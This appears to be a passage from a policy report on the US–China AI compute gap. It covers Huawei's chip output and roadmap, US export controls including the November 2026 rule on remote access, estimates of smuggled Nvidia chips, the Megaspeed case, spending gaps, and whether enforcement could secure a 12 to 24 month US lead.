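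That 1% is a forecast of what Chinese HBM can support, so Huawei's actual output could be higher. The forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Epoch AI sees no sign of more such chips in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap, but TechNode reports that Huawei plans a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If that chip doesn't use HBM, as seems true of the 950PR, the forecast will be too low. The forecast also leaves out smuggling, though smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to matter much. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

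There is only a rough scenario for 2030. Epoch AI assumes that China will make 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Much of that growth depends on a guess that the Ascend 980 of 2029 will have four times the computing power of the 960 with only a third more memory, which would triple the computing power Huawei gets from each gigabyte of memory.

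Huawei's chips remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be Huawei's first chip to come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. This looks too pessimistic about Huawei, because the company says the Ascend 960 is ahead of schedule and its first version will launch in the first quarter of 2027. Rubin would have about nine times the performance of that chip.

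Huawei hopes to overcome the limits of SMIC's process mainly through LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of processor circuits. Two layers fit up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and some signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the chip. Huawei is trying this first on phone chips, where it reports a 54% increase in density. The first AI chip with LogicFolding, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

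AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. They produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and they are larger, so defects ruin a larger share of them. In the earlier example, where 70% of phone-sized dies worked, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of chips with two 800-square-millimetre layers would. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, and US controls don't cover the machines for this. But even before stacking, only 12% of the large dies would work. Nvidia's Feynman chips will reportedly use stacked processors in 2028, two years before Huawei's, with much denser layers.

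### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei is most competitive when it connects its chips into large systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips through fast connections, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. Based on the ratings in Blablová and Rahman, the Huawei system can do about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a rack of 72 B200s, but it uses more than five times as many chips and much more power. Huawei says customers have deployed over 1,000 of these systems, which would contain more than 384,000 chips.

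The newer Atlas 950 system is designed to link up to 8,192 chips, but they cannot all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and 8 groups in the whole system, so data sent to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. This matters less for models made up of many small "experts", only a few of which process each token, because developers can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are tiny. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge the whole system's performance.

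Some of Huawei's plans have also become smaller. TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at HUAWEI CONNECT 2025* (2025) described a 960 system with 15,488 chips, but the version Huawei showed a year later had 4,096. The 2025 plan also included clusters of over 500,000 Ascend 950s. In September 2026 Xu said that Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. If the cluster uses 950s, it would have about 130,000 H100e when complete, more than Horinger but only 12% of Colossus 2.

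Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. If a Huawei 950DT costs $20,000, which is Epoch AI's guess, and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Generating answers for users depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so Huawei's chips may be a reasonable buy for that work, at least where software doesn't slow them down.

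### Models trained on Chinese chips

Until recently, Chinese developers trained almost all their models on foreign hardware. Of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 that Blablová and Rahman examined, over 90% used Western chips. The first model reported to have been trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. China Telecom later trained its TeleChat3 models on Huawei's older Ascend 910B, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*. KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* reports that the TeleChat3 models lagged behind the leading American models on key benchmarks.

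The most impressive case is LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights) and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet to complete its training on Chinese-made chips, and reports that it used over 50,000 of them. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* attributes that number to Meituan itself. But xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* found no total in the company's official material. It also notes that the chips are widely identified as Huawei 910Cs, but that this is inferred from technical clues.

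Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, doesn't name the maker of the chips or give their number. It reports that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days" and more than 35 trillion tokens, and that the team never had to return to an earlier saved version after a failure. That is clearly better than DeepSeek's experience with R2.

Judging by the same figures, the chips seem to have run inefficiently. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 10^25 operations for LongCat-2.0. If the chips were 910Cs, this would have taken about 155,000 chip-days at full rated speed. "Millions" of chip-days means at least 2 million, so the chips would have averaged less than 8% of their rated speed, compared with the 30% to 40% that large runs on Nvidia chips commonly reach. The true percentage could be twice as high if Meituan counted each of the 910C's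 two dies separately, and higher still if its total included experiments.

The resulting model, LongCat-2.0, is good. Meituan reports that it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9%, while the American models in the comparison scored 91% to 94%. Xu expects many more Chinese developers to train on Huawei's 950DT systems from 2027, and says the number will depend on how many chips Huawei can supply.

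## How US export controls work and which chips still reach Chinese firms

Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, three years into the US restrictions (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). The number of foreign chips Chinese companies can get depends on several US rules, on how well the US government enforces them, and increasingly on the Chinese government.

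### What each control blocks

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. Each one covers a different way for China to obtain computing power.

| Control | What needs a US licence | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Selling China AI chips above a set performance | October 2022 |
| Chipmaking machines | Selling China tools for making advanced chips | October 2022, wider since 2023 and 2024 |
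| High-bandwidth memory | Selling China the stacked memory that AI chips use | December 2024 |
| Foundry services | Making AI processors abroad for Chinese designers | Stricter checks since January 2025 |
| Named companies | Selling listed companies anything under US export law | Huawei since 2019 |
| Remote access | Supplying chips to data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | November 2026 |

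Exports that require a licence may still be allowed. The bureau applies a presumption of refusal to some exports and decides on others case by case, so it can loosen a control without repealing it.

Under foreign direct product rules, US export controls also cover items that are made abroad with American technology and never pass through the United States. These rules let Washington restrict memory that SK Hynix makes in South Korea. The December 2024 package created new rules of this kind, introduced the memory controls and added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

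The foundry control addresses a problem that Huawei exposed by buying TSMC wafers through Sophgo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry or packaging company to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the company can show otherwise. Before this rule, a foundry could more easily take a customer's word for what a chip was.

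Controls on finished chips depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence even for chips it wants to install in another country. Some lawyers thought this requirement might have lapsed in 2025, when the Trump administration dropped a broader set of rules, but the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips there from someone else.

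The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company's unlisted affiliates can avoid the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule to cover affiliates of certain listed companies automatically, then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025)).

### From the H800 to the H200

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

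The October 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, in effect an H100 with slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security adjusted the parameters that decide which chips need a licence, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2023) reported. The bureau dropped the link-speed test, which made the H800 a restricted chip. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400.

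In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too. By then China had imported nearly $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI. The US reversed the decision in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume.

Much the same happened with the H200, which combines the H100's processing power with more and faster memory. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the chip from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, provided it was already on sale in the United States. Nvidia received some licences. But Beijing was urging companies to use Chinese chips, and Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report from early November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping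 the H200 to China.

Those 600,000 chips would equal about 600,000 H100e, roughly two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. So American controls are only part of the reason Chinese companies are short of chips. Beijing seems willing to accept a worse shortage now to keep a market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that Chinese companies planning to use the H200 for inference would have to revise their plans.

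### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting was legal because the bureau had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that export law did not cover providing computing power over a network. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a data centre could therefore serve customers in countries to which nobody could ship the chips.

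The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that freedom from 19 November 2026, though it does not regulate the renting directly. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers with chips it already has needs a licence at that point. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

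"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 16,000 per H100, that is about 750 H100e. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. It is low by frontier AI standards. DeepSeek's reported training run for V3, a 2024 model, would take about five months on 750 chips.

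Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees next, and the bureau does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. Chinese technology companies run a lot of this software, so they can keep using some of their foreign chips.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January, so details such as the threshold could still change.

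A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports. The third part tightens the foundry control by removing some of the ways a foundry could show that a chip designer with a Chinese parent company was not ordering an AI chip. In the rule, the bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions.

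The rule has a large gap because sending chips to a data centre inside the United States is not an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

### How much compute Chinese companies were renting

Nobody publishes a total for rented chips, but four rough estimates are possible.

| Basis | Million H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|
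| ChinaTalk's count of clusters | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.8) | End of 2025 |
| Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank | about 1.0 | End of 2026, projected |
| Wang's estimate of a 30% share | about 1.6 | Late 2026 |
| Data-centre capacity leased abroad | about 1.8 | 2026 |

The third row is calculated from the number of chips inside China. Official purchases, Chinese production and SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling add up to about 3.7 million H100e by late 2026. If those are 70% of what Chinese companies use, the 30% outside China comes to 1.6 million. The last row is based on SemiAnalysis's forecast for leased capacity, which implies almost 2 gigawatts in 2026. This is probably too high, since some of that space may be empty or hold ordinary servers.

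A reasonable range for the time just before the rule is therefore 1 million to 1.8 million H100e. The Institute for Progress's projection is at the bottom of that range. It is no higher than ChinaTalk's count from a year earlier, even though Kok and colleagues describe Chinese companies as scrambling for foreign capacity during 2026, so either ChinaTalk's count was too high or the institute's projection is too low.

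The growth that Chinese companies expected in rented compute matters more than the amount they started with. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that their rented compute would grow by 1.8 million H100e in a single year, reaching 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase would have been about twice Huawei's whole output for 2026. If the bureau grants few licences, Chinese companies will lose most of that growth at once, whatever happens to the chips they already rent.

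Chinese companies said within days that the rule would hurt them. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that having less advanced compute could slow the development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Bankers also stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

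Neither executive quantified the damage. Both have some reason to exaggerate it, since they could later blame the rule for disappointing results, but admitting damage can also lower a company's share price. The behaviour of suppliers is better evidence. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

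Ho expects new models to arrive much more slowly, and the big companies to cope best because they invested early in data centres at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals. Chinese chips will not fill the gap quickly. Ho says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The commentators in the Global Times are more hopeful about applications than about frontier models. Xiang Ligang, a telecom expert, told Tao that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", but that China could match or beat the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available.

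### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The rule on renting does not directly affect smuggled chips already in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of the AI compute inside China.

The estimate combines two ways of counting smuggled chips. One counts chips diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China, and the other counts chips offered for resale in China's grey market. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

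Epoch AI built a database of alleged chip diversion from indictments and press investigations. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, and reporters found that another 111,000 or so seemed to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Many of the allegations remain unproven. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but they give an explicit figure for only $510 million of them.

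Epoch AI first reduces the total to account for false reports and chips that never arrived. It treats reports as about 80% accurate and allows that only half of the Supermicro servers, or none of the missing Megaspeed chips, may have gone to China. It then increases the total to include undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of all smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

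A total of 530,000 H100e and a detection rate of 25% imply that about 130,000 H100e were detected, less than half of the chips in the allegations. The same 130,000 would imply total smuggling of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, but only about 165,000 at 80%. The estimate therefore depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the range as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another.

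Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each of which might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without using the grey market. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

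Epoch AI combines the two by running many simulations of each and averaging the results, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range because a high result from one route often offsets a low result from the other. That narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors were independent. Both routes depend partly on what journalists found, and five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true range is probably somewhat wider than the published one.

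### How the other estimates compare

Epoch AI compares its results with earlier work by ChinaTalk and by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
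| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Through 2025, Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. It has reasonable evidence for this. The Supermicro indictment confirms that some of the diverted chips were Blackwells, and the Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, had become the most sought-after chip on the grey market.

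The agreement among the three estimates of chip numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their sales largely from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would therefore affect all three estimates.

SemiAnalysis works from trade data instead. Its estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.4 million H100e, covers most of a year beyond Epoch AI's, which ends in 2025. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in the public trade statistics for 2026. In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, $1 billion bought about 60,000 H100e, so $11 billion would buy about 660,000 at that price. Adding this to Epoch AI's total gives 1.3 million, so the two estimates may well be compatible.

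Server prices are more informative than the mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records. Nanos and colleagues note that China reports importing 75 times as much server hardware from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. They explain that a large mismatch would appear even if every shipment were legal, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went first. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far more than ordinary servers do. However, the trade statistics don't separate AI servers from others, and SemiAnalysis sells the more detailed data behind its total.

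### Megaspeed and the record of enforcement

Megaspeed is one of the largest known cases. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are. If they all went to China, they would make up about a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

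The case also suggests how long enforcement can take. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American officials opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list a month later, but the US government did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia acted. The number of chips Nvidia could ship in a year rose steeply over that period, so a delay of this length leaves room for a great deal of smuggling.

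The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the US government will by default refuse licences to supply them. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, denies diverting restricted chips and calls the listing "erroneous", according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). The United States and Singapore are still investigating Megaspeed.

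At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Because Nvidia sells the chips and has opposed the controls, his admission is stronger evidence than the same statement from a supporter of the controls. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

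## How far the controls explain the compute gap, and where the gap is heading

The controls are only one reason Chinese companies have so much less compute than American ones. Chinese companies also spend far less on data centres, and Beijing has kept out some of the chips that Washington would let them buy. These causes overlap, since a company that can't get chips has little reason to budget for them.

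### What the controls account for

The most direct test of the controls would compare China's share of world compute before and after October 2022, but Epoch AI's import estimates cover only the years since 2022. The trend since then is consistent with effective controls. The share of the world's AI compute owned by Chinese companies was falling at the end of 2025, and the American share of new compute has risen. But an American spending boom could have produced the same trend without any controls.

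The mix of chips is better evidence. China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, a gap that has been attributed partly to the export rules. If the chips in China were as powerful as those elsewhere, the American lead in compute located in each country would shrink from 7 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. That is an upper limit on the effect, because better chips cost more and Chinese companies could not have afforded as many.

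Chinese executives mostly blame the controls too. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that the leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named compute access as a core constraint on competing at the frontier. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic says the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media.

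American AI companies "can't get enough" chips either, according to CNAS (2026), so a shortage in China alone would be weak evidence that the controls caused it. The Chinese executives' complaints are stronger evidence because the executives blame the controls. But they want to buy the chips, and Anthropic selected their statements to support its own policy.

### Money

The research firm Rhodium Group surveyed 13 Chinese companies and expects China's spending on AI infrastructure to double to $139 billion in 2026 (*Examining China's AI Financing*). The credit-rating agency Moody's gives similar figures for the biggest technology companies (Caixin Global, *Chinese Cloud Firms’ AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers*, 2026). The revenue gap is wider. A Chinese news report by 张, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives the firm-by-firm numbers from Epoch AI's October study. Bamboo Works' *China’s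 AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* compares how much start-ups have raised.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 (Rhodium) | $139 billion | about $800 billion | about 6 to 1 |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 (Moody's) | $140 to $165 billion | over $785 billion | 5 or 6 to 1 |
| Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 (six Chinese companies; OpenAI and Anthropic) | about $11 billion | about $105 billion | about 10 to 1 |
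| Money raised, first quarter of 2026 (all Chinese AI start-ups; OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) | $16 billion | $172 billion | about 11 to 1 |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so the six companies' true AI revenue is somewhat higher.

Much of the revenue gap has little to do with chips. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, but consumers pay less in China. Subscriptions to MiniMax's video generator and Zhipu's chatbot cost $8 to $12, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Chinese developers also give away their model weights, which lets other companies sell the same model for less. Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 while selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of OpenRouter's traffic for the model fell from 88% to 22%.

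Chinese companies are also running short of cash. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Free cash flow at five big American companies also fell, from $191 billion to $14 billion, but they raised $163 billion in debt in the same half-year, mainly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, so they are more exposed to a fall in the stock market.

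Investors are, however, willing to fund Chinese AI. 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a summary of Rhodium's study, reports that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from stock-market listings and private investors in the first eight months of 2026. In all of 2025 they raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors. Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. The state provides about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI but a much larger share of investment in chips and servers, where state-backed investors provide 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%.

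Tencent's spending is the clearest sign that the chip shortage itself holds budgets down. It fell during 2025 because the company had trouble getting chips, according to Rhodium, while Alibaba had its own chips and better access to data centres abroad. In the second quarter of 2026, with more Chinese chips on sale and access to the H200 apparently easing, Tencent's capital spending was 176% higher than a year earlier. These figures don't support Caixin Global's July commentary, *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026), which described Chinese AI investment as sputtering.

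A rough calculation helps separate the effect of China's smaller budgets from the effect of the controls. If Chinese companies could spend their 2026 budgets on the same chips at the same prices as American companies, the United States would add about six times as much compute as China. If they had to spend everything on Huawei chips, the United States would add about 20 times as much, because an Nvidia B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as a Huawei 950DT, according to Epoch AI's price estimates.

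The actual gap in the compute each side can use has been near the low end of that range, because Chinese companies have smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. So before November 2026 the controls may have changed where Chinese companies got their compute and what they paid for it more than how much they got. But the calculation assumes that Chinese budgets would have been the same without the controls, and Tencent's case suggests they would have been larger.

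### Beijing's own restrictions

In March 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) estimated that the American rule on the H200 could allow exports of up to one million chips. IFP thought these would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make itself in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese production would be higher, which would make the two amounts about equal.

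Either way, a million H200s would add a lot to one year's supply but only modestly to the total. The earlier estimates for chips inside China and chips rented abroad add up to roughly 5.3 million H100e that Chinese companies could use in late 2026. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing reportedly held up in Hong Kong would raise that by 11%, and a full million would raise it by 19%. A gap of 7 to 1 would become about 6 to 1.

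Beijing's restrictions therefore explain a small part of the gap so far, though their share would grow if Washington approved newer chips and Beijing refused those too. The restrictions are also partly a response to the controls, since a government whose companies lost access to the H800 and the H20 has reason to doubt that it can depend on the H200. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart 2026) reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist. Given the grey market in Nvidia chips and the rush to rent them abroad, government pressure is a better explanation for this than the buyers' own preferences.

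### Could enforcement secure a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Supporters of the controls think stricter enforcement would widen the gap in models as well as in chips. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. That forecast depends on the United States and its allies stopping smuggling and remote access, tightening the controls on chipmaking machines, and preventing distillation. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time as "at least several months" and did not show how it got from that estimate to 12 to 24 months.

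Converting the compute gap into time gives a rough check on the number. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At that rate, a country with a sixth of the American total is about two years behind in compute. The lag in models is much shorter. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026 (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*). Each month of lag in compute has therefore corresponded to roughly a week of lag in models.

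If enforcement doubled the compute gap to 12 to 1, China would be another nine months behind in compute. If each month of compute lag continued to delay its models by the same amount, they would trail by about nine months in all. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, after the November rule, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which happens to match this estimate. For the US lead to reach 12 to 24 months, each month of compute lag would have to delay Chinese models by more than it has so far.

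Anthropic expects that because blocking distillation should lengthen the lag in models even if the compute gap stays the same, and because recursive self-improvement would make a lead in compute matter more. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has shown that the American companies can stop distillation. The low end of Anthropic's range therefore seems possible if most of the measures work, while 24 months would probably also require a strong effect from recursive self-improvement.

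### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, loses sales because of the controls, argues that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* notes his warning that DeepSeek models running on Huawei chips would be "horrible" for the United States. RealClearWire (2025) quotes the market-research company Yole Group, which found that China had been speeding up work on an independent chip industry "since the US started the semiconductor trade war". China already had 21% of the world's foundry capacity, and Yole expected it to have 30% by 2030.

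China's ambition is older than the controls. It published a national chip plan in 2014, which aimed for world leadership in every part of the supply chain by 2030 (Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*). A state investment fund known as the Big Fund followed from that plan, and ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives the size of each round:

| Year | Size (billion yuan) | Growth on the previous round |
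|---|---|---|
| First round, from 2014 | 139 | |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

The fund was already growing before 2022, and it grew somewhat faster afterwards. ChinaTalk links the 2019 round to the shock of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best Go players, and the 2024 round to ChatGPT. But the United States restricted Huawei in 2019 and advanced chips in 2022, so American pressure could explain part of both increases. The timing shows that the controls didn't start China's drive for self-reliance, though they may still have sped it up, as Huang claims.

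The production record is also mixed. In August 2023 Huawei surprised analysts with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on older machines (Wilse-Samson, in *Chapter 4*). The phone came out only ten months after the broad controls of October 2022, so SMIC must have begun work on the chip before then, possibly in response to the restrictions on Huawei. Progress since has been slower than Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, it found that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power to 2%.

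The controls increase demand for Huawei's chips but also limit their supply. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia but are exploring domestic alternatives. Those customers also give investors a reason to fund factories. But Washington also restricts chipmaking machines and memory, which limits how much the factories can produce, so the extra demand does little to raise Huawei's output now. It could raise output considerably around 2030, when today's investments mature.

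Huang's case is therefore stronger against controls on finished chips than against controls on the machines and memory that Chinese factories need. It also assumes that China would accept depending on American chips. Beijing's refusal of the H20 and most of the H200s is evidence that it would not, or at least not for long.

The controls cost Nvidia little revenue while chips are scarce, since it can sell most of what it makes elsewhere. They would cost it more in a slump. The Trump administration tried to get both revenue and leverage by allowing conditional sales and taking a share of the proceeds. Critics of those sales quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* worry that American companies could end up financing the Chinese systems meant to replace them.

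### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, projects the compute gap under two American policies. It compares all compute installed in the United States with all compute Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

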